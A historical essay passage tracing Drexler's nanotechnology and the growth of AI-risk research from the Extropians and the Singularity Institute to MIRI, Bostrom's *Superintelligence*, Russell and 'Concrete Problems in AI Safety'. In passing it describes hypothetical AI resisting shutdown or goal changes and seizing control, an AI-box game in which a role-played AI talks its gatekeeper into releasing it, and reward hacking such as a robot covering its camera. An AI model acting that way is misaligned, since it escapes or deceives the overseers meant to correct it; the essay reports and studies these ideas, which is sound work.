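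Most of the scientists remember it differently. Rohrer knew of no respectable work in the field that Drexler had influenced. Eigler said that every practising scientist he knew considered Drexler's contributions "wrong at best, dangerous at worse". Toumey concluded that the field owed much more to the scanning tunnelling microscope than to Drexler or Feynman. The physicist Richard Jones, whose view McCray broadly shares, sees nanotechnology mostly as a sociological phenomenon, a way of organising and connecting research in separate fields. If so, the chemists and physicists brought their own science to nanotechnology and did not need Drexler's.

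The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Drexler told Toumey that he would never claim to have inspired most of what people now call nanotechnology. He said it continued older work in chemistry, materials science and microscopy, and was linked to him mainly by its name and some of the excitement. But he did have some scientific influence. Carl Pabo, a noted protein designer, said Drexler was a key source of his motivation. In the 1981 paper's first 13 years, scientists cited it 56 times, almost as often as Feynman's lecture, which they cited 63 times.

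A speech and a web page show that Drexler's ideas had reached Washington, but not that Congress would have voted differently without them. Funders also had other reasons to support the field. Smith estimated in 1998, before the initiative existed, that it already received more than $1 billion a year internationally. On this evidence, the scientists adopted Drexler's term and probably received some of the money it brought in, but little of their science came from him.

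The distancing worked well for them. Congress funded nanotechnology generously in spite of Joy's essay and Crichton's novel, and companies could sell sunscreen without having to discuss whether nanotechnology might destroy the world. But it hindered the testing of Drexler's original ideas, because the people with the right microscopes to test them now had good professional reasons to avoid him. Jones remarked in 2006 that Drexler's had become "the name that can't be spoken in polite society". This is close to a reputation trap, although no experiment testing his ideas had failed.

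Drexler was partly responsible for his own exclusion. For more than 20 years he had offered theory and computer models to people who wanted experiments, and he began his open letter by accusing Smalley of misrepresenting him. Luke Muehlhauser later studied why Drexler's field grew so slowly, looking for lessons for other new fields.

### Oxford and another new name

Drexler had already begun to give up the word "nanotechnology", which he had made famous. He told Smalley that he now called his long-term goal "molecular manufacturing" because the older term could mean so many other things. He also narrowed the proposal. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper that, as the Foresight Institute notes, emphasised the advantages of desktop factories over microscopic machines that copy themselves. A desktop factory cannot escape and consume the environment, so this change removed most of the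 grey goo problem. By then, however, the image of swarming robots was much better known than his revised proposal.

In 2011 Drexler moved to the University of Oxford as an academic visitor in a programme on the impacts of future technology. McCray saw the move as part of a rehabilitation and asked, "What could be more Establishment than Oxford?" Drexler's 2013 book *Radical Abundance* introduced yet another name, "atomically precise manufacturing", which he defined as using machinery based on nanoscale devices to make products with atomic precision.

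McCray thought the new name, "atomically precise manufacturing", was a good strategy because it was more exact than "nanotechnology", it excluded subjects such as the effect of tiny particles on fish, and "manufacturing" suggested jobs. But he also recognised that it referred to the proposal of the 1980s. Like Tarter's "technosignatures", the name made clear what its users wanted, and it had some success with officials. The US Department of Energy held a workshop on the subject in 2015 and later funded a few projects under that name, though these were tiny compared with the mainstream programme. Drexler turned increasingly to AI, and in 2019 he published a long report at Oxford on how superintelligent systems might develop.

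The first step of Drexler's 1981 plan, designing new proteins, has since won scientific acclaim. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for doing it by computer, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for an AI system that predicts how natural proteins fold. Drexler had argued that design would prove easier than prediction, and chemists did manage design decades before prediction. Protein designers succeeded without needing his term or his reputation, and most of them want new medicines and enzymes, not factories. The third step, moving from protein machines to general-purpose assemblers that can build almost anything, is still a proposal, and nobody knows how many reliable reactions Smalley's list would contain.

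## AI risk among singularitarians and transhumanists, 1991 to 2012

The scientists who built nanotechnology distanced themselves from Drexler. In AI, eminent scientists were among the first to warn that machines might take over, but they did not found a field to study the risk. The people who did came largely from Drexler's circles.

### Warnings without a field

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, argued in 1951 that computers would probably overtake their inventors, and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Norbert Wiener, the father of cybernetics, warned that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The most influential version of the idea came from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity.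 Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Neither Turing nor Good had a thinking machine to study. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views on such machines (Burden, 2023, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked". In 1970 he suggested that someone set up an association to discuss the implications of superintelligence, but nobody did.

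AI researchers, meanwhile, were struggling to make their programs work at all in the real world. Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how programs that did well in the laboratory proved useless outside it. Even picking up a ball took an overwhelming amount of computation. Academics and funders no longer wanted the label "AI", so researchers narrowed their claims and worked on vision or speech instead of whole minds. The narrower work was useful, but it made questions about the consequences of success seem distant, even silly. Khatchadourian thinks this narrowing also left outsiders free to imagine what the technology might become.

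### The Extropians

Many of those outsiders met through the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation whose mailing list started in 1991. Extropians were libertarian transhumanists who hoped to abolish disease and death through genetic modification, nanotechnology or "uploading" (copying a mind into a computer), and they wanted superintelligent AI to help. They also discussed cryonics and space colonisation. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist who belonged to the group, said being in it was like listening in on the early Surrealists.

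The Extropians overlapped heavily with Drexler's followers. The economist Robin Hanson had read an early draft of *Engines of Creation* before he joined the list. Another member, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was a teenager who never went to college. He had read the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who predicted a "singularity" beyond which nobody could foresee events, and had then decided to devote his life to the subject. Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, but many Extropians were more interested in living forever.

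In May 2000, Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, discussed starting an organisation at a gathering hosted by Drexler's Foresight Institute. That July they founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which meant to build the machine that Good had described. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, quotes the purpose that the institute gave on its tax forms until 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

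### From building AI to making it friendly

Yudkowsky was at first excited about superintelligence but came to fear it. Building on Good's argument, he reasoned that if the first AI able to improve itself did so very quickly, it might soon have "nearly absolute physical power over our world", and everything would then depend on its goals. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he proposed giving it the goal of becoming more benevolent and letting it correct its idea of benevolence as it learned. He later suggested that it should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, wherever their wishes agreed. He left open how much agreement this would require. Burden describes this proposal as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint.

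The institute gradually moved from building AI towards preventing a disaster. Burden cannot say exactly when, though the purpose on the tax forms changed in 2007. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, later described the institute's mission as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Even then, the institute had not clearly given up the idea of building a friendly superintelligence before anyone else built a dangerous one, an idea that resembled Drexler's answer to the dangers of assemblers.

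Outsiders had little to judge the institute by. It published almost none of its technical research from 2005 to 2007, partly because it feared speeding up the development of AI. Yudkowsky played a game in which he was an imprisoned AI trying to persuade another person, the gatekeeper, to release it. *Timeline of AI safety* lists three games between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper let the AI out each time. This suggests that people are easier to persuade than they expect, but computer scientists could learn little about AI from it. Yudkowsky also came to regard most of his writing from before 2002 as obsolete.

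### Money and the Singularity Summits

The institute was small until it found rich supporters. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $100,000 in February 2006, and he and Jaan Tallinn became the main funders of early work on AI risk. Its budget in 2009 was still only $541,080.

Its most visible activity was a conference, the Singularity Summit. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in *Singularity Summit* that it founded the event with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The first Summit, held at Stanford on 13 May 2006, was free, and its announcement, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* (2006), presented Kurzweil as the keynote speaker. By 2009 the Summit filled a hall in New York with more than 800 people, and a weekend ticket cost $498. In the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, Myers (2009) called the speakers "tech soothsayers". They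 included the philosopher David Chalmers and Aubrey de Grey, who studied how to defeat ageing.

The Summits gave the institute access to scientists and wealthy technologists whom it would otherwise have struggled to meet. They also tied it to Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with machines and predicted the singularity for 2045. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could predict the arrival of superhuman AI from the growth of computing power, as Kurzweil did. He also did not expect humans and machines to merge first, and he rejected the claim that things would turn out well by default. The institute was therefore relying on a famous optimist to attract an audience that it wanted to warn about a catastrophe, and many people who heard about the Summits never learned that the two men disagreed.

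### Bostrom and Oxford

Nick Bostrom joined the Extropians' discussions in the mid-1990s as a graduate student. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association to promote a more academic kind of transhumanism. In an early case of distancing, he kept the transhumanists' goals but moved away from the Extropians' politics and tone. In 2002 he introduced the concept of existential risk, which covers human extinction and any disaster from which humanity could never recover. The next year he published his best-known thought experiment, in which a superintelligent AI given the task of making paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips. The AI has no malice and prevents people from switching it off only because that would mean fewer paperclips.

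By then Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) tells how Bostrom learned that James Martin, a computing entrepreneur turned futurist, was planning to pay for research at Oxford on the future. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest donation up to then. A small part of it paid for Bostrom's new Future of Humanity Institute, enough to support a few people for three years. Sandberg, a fellow Extropian, was one of Bostrom's first hires, and Drexler joined later.

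Oxford's name made the subject more respectable, though the institute's early research was mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. One of its main projects, on improving cognition, had European Union funding. In 2008 Bostrom co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which included a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI alongside chapters on asteroid impacts and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had no degree and had previously published outside academia. In Ough's view, Yudkowsky's ideas entered academia when he later worked with Bostrom.

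Bostrom told Khatchadourian that "cranks" had traditionally occupied the subject, and that other academics stayed away because they "don't want to be conflated with flaky, crackpot type of things". He was describing a reputation trap, and he had himself spent years among some of the people who made academics wary.

### Jokes about the rapture

Critics most often compared belief in the singularity to religion. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe" and compared the singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven. In 2012 Rees helped to found the Cambridge centre that would study AI risk, so he evidently thought the danger deserved attention despite his doubts about Vinge and Kurzweil.

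In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a special issue on the singularity. Its introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, complained that believers conveniently predicted immortality within their own lifetimes, and that "fixation on death avoidance" got in the way of a real argument. It also said the science press was too kind to them. Editors who would have been ashamed to run a story about UFOs were happy to run one about the singularity, because some of its advocates had impressive achievements in other fields. On this account, the press treated singularity advocates better than Congress had treated SETI astronomers, whom it laughed at.

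In his article for the issue, the science writer John Horgan concluded that the singularity was "a religious rather than a scientific vision" (quoted in The Dish's *The Singularity*, 2008), and wanted scientists and engineers to work on poverty and climate change instead. Two years later, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he called the movement a cult and the 2008 Summit "a revival meeting for the faithful". He also objected on scientific grounds to Kurzweil's argument that the brain could not be too hard to copy because its design had to fit into a genome that compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept finding more complexity, and that the first draft of the human genome had led to few new treatments in ten years. This was a fair criticism of Kurzweil's timetable, but it had little to do with whether a superintelligent AI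 would be dangerous if somebody built one.

Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008, and by his own account it went badly because he assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. He admitted the mistake years later in the introduction to a second interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, where he wrote that Yudkowsky "is no one's follower". When Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the singularity an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky replied, "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people."

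What matters, Yudkowsky said, is how much an AI gains by improving itself. Suppose that an improvement of size δ makes it clever enough to find another of size *k*δ, which leads to another of size *k*²δ, and so on. The total gain is

δ + *k*δ + *k*²δ + …

If *k* is less than 1, the improvements shrink and their total can never exceed δ/(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.5, all the later improvements together add as much as the first. If *k* stays above 1, every improvement is larger than the one before it. With *k* at 1.1, the improvement after 50 rounds is more than 100 times as large as the first. Nobody knew the value of *k* or whether it would stay constant, and Kurzweil's feelings about death were not evidence on either question.

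Yudkowsky was right about the logic, but motives still matter when people have to take an expert's judgement on trust, and many of Kurzweil's predictions required a lot of trust. In an interview quoted on Slashdot (2008), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had spoken at a Summit, said that Kurzweil's "desperate hopes seriously cloud his scientific objectivity". Those hopes are a good reason to discount Kurzweil's confidence. The same objection is weaker against Yudkowsky, because someone who simply wanted comfort would be unlikely to conclude that superintelligence would probably kill everyone unless people first solved a very hard problem.

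### What AI researchers thought

Some AI researchers were willing to discuss the singularity. The AAAI, the main American AI association, invited Kurzweil to speak to its fellows in July 2006 on why machines would pass Turing's test of intelligence within 25 years (Chao and Aggarwal 2006, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*). In April of that year, the AI researcher Benjamin Kuipers (2006) considered in *What about the Singularity?* the possibility that a superintelligent machine would destroy humanity, deliberately or by accident. He wrote that people might laugh at the idea in 2050, but also that they might not.

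The best evidence of what leading researchers thought comes from a panel that Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up in 2008 as president of the AAAI. Its 25 members included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun (AAAI, *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*). After months of discussion by email and phone, they met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The panel's group on long-term risks suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and directing attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

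The idea's association with futurism and science fiction clearly influenced how the panel saw it. Horvitz and Selman attributed the "radical views" to futurists, science-fiction authors and films, and mentioned Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov but neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom. Some panellists also thought people outside the field had created a false sense of urgency. Even so, the panel's members agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could estimate its likelihood. David McAllester, who led the long-term group, told Khatchadourian that he would not claim to be 99 per cent certain that people were safe for 50 years.

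The panellists' doubts also had a basis in their own work, since AI had made slow progress for decades and robots could barely see or hear. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, the panel's co-chair, Selman, recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed alarmist. He added that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. On his account, technical progress did more to persuade them than any change in the reputation of the people giving the warnings.

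The stigma probably mattered more to people who could not draw on AI research of their own. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), a graduate student in mathematics wrote that most of the clever people he knew who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find him credible. He blamed remarks such as Yudkowsky's suggestion that, if a meteorite killed him, a colleague would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety". The student argued that such claims, even if true, increased the danger by putting listeners off the whole subject. He had raised this with the institute's president, Michael Vassar, and understood him to say that anyone so easily put off was too irrational to be useful. In 2014 the student added a note that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative. His evidence was anecdotal, but he wanted more people to work on existential risk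 and had no wish to discredit the subject.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, took the subject seriously but advised against giving the institute money. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that the risks from AI were enormous and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". He spent much of the next two years talking to the institute's supporters. On 11 May 2012, in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky 2012), he explained at length why GiveWell did not recommend the institute. He objected to its arguments and its record, not to its transhumanism.

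He first asked readers to imagine that the institute had designed a superintelligent AI, believed it had a watertight argument that the AI was friendly, and had 100 of the world's most qualified people check it. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. Cryptographers have had decades of practice, yet they often prove a system secure and then discover an error in the proof or in their definition of security. The institute, as he understood its plan, would stake everything on a complicated, untested theory.

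Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called "tool AI". Such a program would calculate which action best achieves a goal and show it to the user instead of carrying it out, as Google Maps does with routes. He thought a very intelligent system could work this way and help people solve the problem of making an AI friendly. The institute assumed that an advanced AI would be an agent acting on its own goals, but he found no clear argument for this in its publications. Supporters told him that people would build agents anyway to gain an advantage over rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of friendliness, so stopping them was a matter for security measures.

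Developers have since turned AI models into agents because agents are useful, so his supporters' reply was stronger than he acknowledged. But much of his case did not depend on tool AI. His complaint about untested theory applied to any design, and it would have applied to a more respectable institute with the same plan.

Karnofsky was just as critical of the organisation. Its staff published little research and seemed to spend most of their time writing blog posts and teaching people to think more rationally. In an interview with the institute the year before, Karnofsky (2011) had learned that Vassar was planning an expert panel on subjects such as nutrition. The institute's supporters seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, but he saw no achievements to justify this. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, equal to more than a fifth of that year's budget.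 He could find no statement in which its famous backers, Thiel and Kurzweil, endorsed its specific views, and he suspected from what they said at the Summits that they disagreed with those views.

Some donors thought none of this mattered, because the stakes were so high. Bostrom had argued that the future could contain so many lives that even a minute reduction in the risk of extinction would be worth more than saving a billion people today. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure, but not if he had no idea of the probability and had only been told a story with a huge payoff. Nick Beckstead, commenting on the 2010 post, replied that people can be sure a risk is above some low threshold without knowing its exact size. That is a good answer to anyone who doubts the danger, but Karnofsky mainly doubted that this charity could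 reduce it. The institute's own leaders also rejected the argument from tiny probabilities.

Luke Muehlhauser, who became the institute's executive director in 2011, read a draft of the critique before Karnofsky published it. He replied that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past incompetence, and that the institute had never clearly explained why the others were wrong. He had already introduced a strategic plan, a donor database and proper bookkeeping. By March 2012 the institute had more peer-reviewed papers due out that year than it had published in the previous eleven years.

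### Money, people and patience

Karnofsky published his critique on Less Wrong, a website that had grown out of Yudkowsky's blog posts and whose readers included many of the Singularity Institute's donors. The people around the institute argued constantly, whereas cold fusion researchers had stopped criticising one another once they were outcasts. Hanson, for instance, had debated Yudkowsky in 2008 over whether an AI could improve itself as suddenly as Yudkowsky feared. But few of the participants built AI systems, so they did not bring much expertise to these arguments.

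They also worked on AI risk when almost nobody else would. In early 2012 the only major research institutes concerned mainly with existential risk were Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's. Universities had contributed little beyond Oxford's name and offices, and Martin had paid for the Oxford researchers' first years. The blog posts that Karnofsky considered a distraction attracted readers who later became researchers and donors. A few people in the industry were also listening. In a conversation published by GiveWell (2011), Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, had urged other developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right".

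Some more respectable people could have started the field. In 2004 Richard Posner, an eminent American judge and legal scholar, discussed the danger of superintelligent AI in his book *Catastrophe*, apparently without drawing on Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Like Turing, Wiener and Good, he moved on to other subjects. Other people laughed at the transhumanists for expecting superintelligence to arrive in their own lifetimes and determine whether they lived forever or died, but that expectation was largely why they kept working on the problem for years with little money or academic credit.

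## AI risk takes new names and enters universities, 2012 to 2022

In June 2012, a month after Karnofsky published his critique, the Singularity Institute asked readers of Less Wrong whether its name was keeping AI researchers and other useful people away.

### The institute sells the word "Singularity"

*Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* describes how a potential supporter sent the institute's short summary to an AI researcher and asked whether it was serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity", apparently read no further, and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves of accelerating technological change, which the summary did not mention. A friend in Britain avoided the word because people he knew thought that kind of singularity "a bit mental". The institute offered alternatives including the Center for AI Safety and the I. J. Good Institute, and readers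 added others, such as the Center for Slightly Less Probable Extinction. One reader had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the institute because of its name. Another doubted that a better name would have helped, since many of the institute's premises seemed more far-fetched than the singularity.

The institute said it would almost certainly keep its name for another year. But on 6 December Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, along with the institute's brand and web domain. Kurzweil had co-founded the university, which taught business leaders and officials about new technology. The institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two, and at the end of January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

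MIRI announced that it was changing its name because of the sale, and gave "market research" as a reason for choosing the new one. Researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". MIRI admitted that the new name did not explain what the organisation did, and called this "a feature, not a bug".

A wish to shed stigma probably did not cause the renaming, but it did influence the choice of name. The sale explains the timing, and the confusion with Kurzweil was real. The name "Center for AI Safety", which several readers had liked best, would have avoided that confusion just as well (another organisation took it in 2022). The researchers' remark about partisanship suggests why MIRI chose a vaguer name that mentions neither safety nor risk.

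In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), its director, Luke Muehlhauser, told donors that the institute had spent 12 years mostly on "movement-building" and would now "Pivot to Research". It put most of the money from the sale into a fund for a "Friendly AI team". It had already moved its rationality training, which Karnofsky considered a distraction, to a separate organisation, after asking readers to suggest a name for that organisation too in *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*. In MIRI's *March Newsletter*, Muehlhauser announced "major changes" to its public communications, the departure of its media director and a three-week mathematics workshop.

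Like NASA's "High Resolution Microwave Survey", the new name described a method and left out the purpose. NASA's renaming failed because Congress had already been arguing about SETI for years. Most AI researchers had never argued about the Singularity Institute, so a dull name was more likely to work with them. Some were willing to listen even under the old name. Eight days after the sale, the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA gave the institute's visitors half an hour in its big lecture hall.

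### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The name of the problem changed as well. Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" meant AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however its designers achieve this. Less Wrong readers advised against putting the term in the institute's name, because outsiders would imagine androids befriending people.

UofL News, the University of Louisville's news service, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with coining "AI safety" in 2011. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy called for a new science that would develop machines able to prove they were safe, even while improving themselves. He thought it misguided to let machines make ethical decisions or to give them rights, and wanted engineers to treat AI as a hazard. He took the proposal further in *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, written with Joshua Fox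 of the Singularity Institute. The term that later seemed the most respectable therefore came partly from the institute's own circle. The word "safety" was familiar from cars and medicines and did not indicate how large the danger was, so researchers could work on AI safety without believing, or even considering, that AI might kill everyone.

Bostrom preferred the name "the control problem", but neither MIRI nor Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, liked it. In November 2014 Russell wrote publicly of the "value alignment problem", and at about the same time MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned" in drafts of its research plan. People at MIRI remember Russell suggesting the word. He has reportedly denied coining the name, and two other researchers had written about "value alignment" in 2002.

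Russell used "value alignment" to mean that machines should have goals that match human values. MIRI dropped "value" because it thought that teaching a machine what people value was only part of the problem. At first it called a system aligned if it reliably pursued beneficial goals, but by 2016 it was using the word for systems that served their operators' interests. By Burden's definition, a system is aligned if it acts on the values of some specified party, which could be one individual, an organisation or humanity as a whole, so a dictator's AI could be perfectly aligned. "Alignment" sounded more technical than "friendly AI", which had sounded naive, but it left out the requirement that the AI be good for people in general.

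### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The founders of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wanted to lend the university's reputation to neglected risks. The centre was in the news by November 2012. CNET's headline, "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk", kept the old joke about robots but linked the subject to a famous university. The centre recruited Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as advisers.

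Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, judged it much clearer and more rigorous than previous writing on the subject, which consisted mostly of conference papers, essay collections and journalism. Bostrom's central argument is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so high intelligence does not guarantee a sensible goal, and that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals. A superintelligent machine with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reasons to take control from people, and its designers could choose badly despite good intentions. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might bury them in concrete coffins on heroin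 drips.

Bostrom also put the idea of an intelligence explosion into a simple formula:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While people supply most of the effort, their numbers and ability limit it. Past a "crossover point", the system supplies most of the effort, so each improvement increases the effort available for the next. Intelligence grows exponentially if effort grows in proportion to it and recalcitrance stays the same, but grows only at a steady rate if recalcitrance rises as fast as effort.

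Critics disputed both parts of Bostrom's fraction. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve faster. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought machines might reach a limit of complexity that also constrains brains, which could explain why whales are not superintelligent despite their large brains. Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it, and he could not see how one project would outpace the rest of the world. Brundage agreed that Bostrom had not settled the matter and had offered few concrete policy proposals, but thought he had refuted the "null hypothesis" that people could safely ignore the subject.

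Some of the book's ideas had circulated on mailing lists and blogs for years. Bostrom took from Yudkowsky, for example, the suggestion that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Publication by Oxford University Press and praise from Bill Gates and Musk brought such ideas to many new readers. They also brought a backlash, including a January 2015 *Popular Science* article headlined "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". Brundage complained that many critics pointed to the limits of current AI, although Bostrom had said that superintelligence might be decades away and that making it safe could take just as long.

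### A textbook author joins in

AI researchers could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher, but Russell was harder to dismiss because he had co-written the leading AI textbook. Its 2009 edition had already discussed the intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky. In his November 2014 essay, Russell wrote that nobody needed to prove AI would end the world. He asked for "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility", according to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014).

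He gave an argument that engineers could follow. If a machine controls a hundred variables and its objective depends on only ten of them, it will often push the other ninety to extreme values, because its objective gives them no weight. A system told to cool a building as cheaply as possible might shut out the fresh air. If the machine is powerful enough and people care about one of the ninety, the result could be a disaster, even if the machine is neither conscious nor malicious.

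Russell also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford to show how badly an expert can misjudge what is possible. Rutherford called atomic energy "moonshine" in September 1933, the day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell acknowledged that one such example proves little about AI. *Nature*'s David Lindley had earlier offered Rutherford as a model for dismissing cold fusion.

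His most important move was to argue that AI researchers should regard alignment as part of their job, as fusion researchers regard containment. In slides published by the Future of Life Institute, he added that even machines less intelligent than humans would need alignment if they worked among people. This gave researchers who thought superintelligence was centuries away a reason to work on the problem.

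### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark had helped found in 2014, held a private conference with the Cambridge centre. Tallinn paid for it, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the conference brought leading AI developers from universities and companies to San Juan for a long weekend with economists, lawyers and ethicists. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from repeating what others had said without permission, so sceptical researchers could attend without press coverage. By contrast, NASA had invited the press to watch the start of its SETI search, and the Singularity Summits had sold tickets.

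Afterwards, participants and others signed an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". The first 70 or so signatories listed in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) include the president of the AAAI, all three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also signed, as did Eric Horvitz, whose report on the sceptical AAAI panel six years earlier had mentioned neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom.

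The letter's wording helped, since hardly anyone would object to robust and beneficial AI. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out suitable projects in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, published in the AAAI's own magazine. Daniel Dewey had been a research associate at MIRI two years earlier. They described the aim as getting the most benefit from AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", a mild phrase for risks that could include extinction. A signature on the letter therefore shows that a researcher thought the work worth doing, but not whether he or she thought AI might cause a catastrophe.

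Musk soon gave $10 million for such research, of which $1.5 million went towards a centre under Bostrom. That summer the Future of Life Institute made 37 grants, many to academics with no connection to the singularity movement. In 2016 Berkeley opened a Center for Human-Compatible AI under Russell, with most of its initial funding from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The field was still tiny. Yampolskiy wrote in the World Economic Forum's *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016) that only about a dozen people in it had formal training in a relevant subject, such as computer science, ethics or psychology.

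### Problems that researchers could test

MIRI's mathematicians were studying idealised agents. Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build a machine that would let people switch it off, assuming that it gives every outcome a score and acts to get the highest. If being switched off scores too low, the machine will resist, and if it scores too high, the machine will misbehave so that someone switches it off. The designers could balance the scores to make the machine indifferent, but it would then have reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless things went very well. The result was neat and worrying, but machine-learning researchers in 2015 had no such agent to experiment on.

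In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Most of them worked at Google or OpenAI. They defined accidents as harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and illustrated five causes with an ordinary cleaning robot:

- *Side effects*: the robot knocks over a vase because going through it is quicker.
- *Reward hacking*: if its reward depends on seeing no mess, it covers its camera.
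- *Scalable oversight*: it should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, and it cannot ask its owner about every object.
- *Safe exploration*: it may try out new ways to mop, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- *Distributional shift*: habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Several of these problems are small versions of older worries. A robot that covers its camera satisfies its instructions without doing what its owner wanted, like Bostrom's paperclip maker. But a graduate student could build a simulated robot, measure how often it did this and publish an improvement. Amodei and his co-authors wrote that researchers could discuss accidents productively without bringing in superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion vague.

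"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" narrowed the claim, a strategy that worked better here than it had for cold fusion because the small problems were undoubtedly real. But a solution for the paper's cleaning robot might fail for a machine clever enough to deceive the people testing it. The paper still had ties to the founders through Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it and had attended the Singularity Institute's week of Friendly AI mathematics in November 2012.

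Researchers also kept studying the original question of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and specialists began to criticise the arguments that it could. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version usually precedes a new technology, so AI was unlikely to leap suddenly ahead. Eric Drexler, by now at Oxford, proposed in 2019 that advanced AI might consist of many services with limited tasks, with no single agent that could take over. Ben Garfinkel, another Oxford researcher, criticised the claim that most possible goals would make an AI dangerous. He pointed out that most possible ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one of them open, but engineers do not choose designs at random. Burden thinks the case for catastrophe survived these objections in a weaker but better-tested form. Cold fusion had lacked this kind of criticism in its early years. However, most of these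 critics also worked on AI risk and had some interest in keeping it a serious subject.

### Muehlhauser's three warnings

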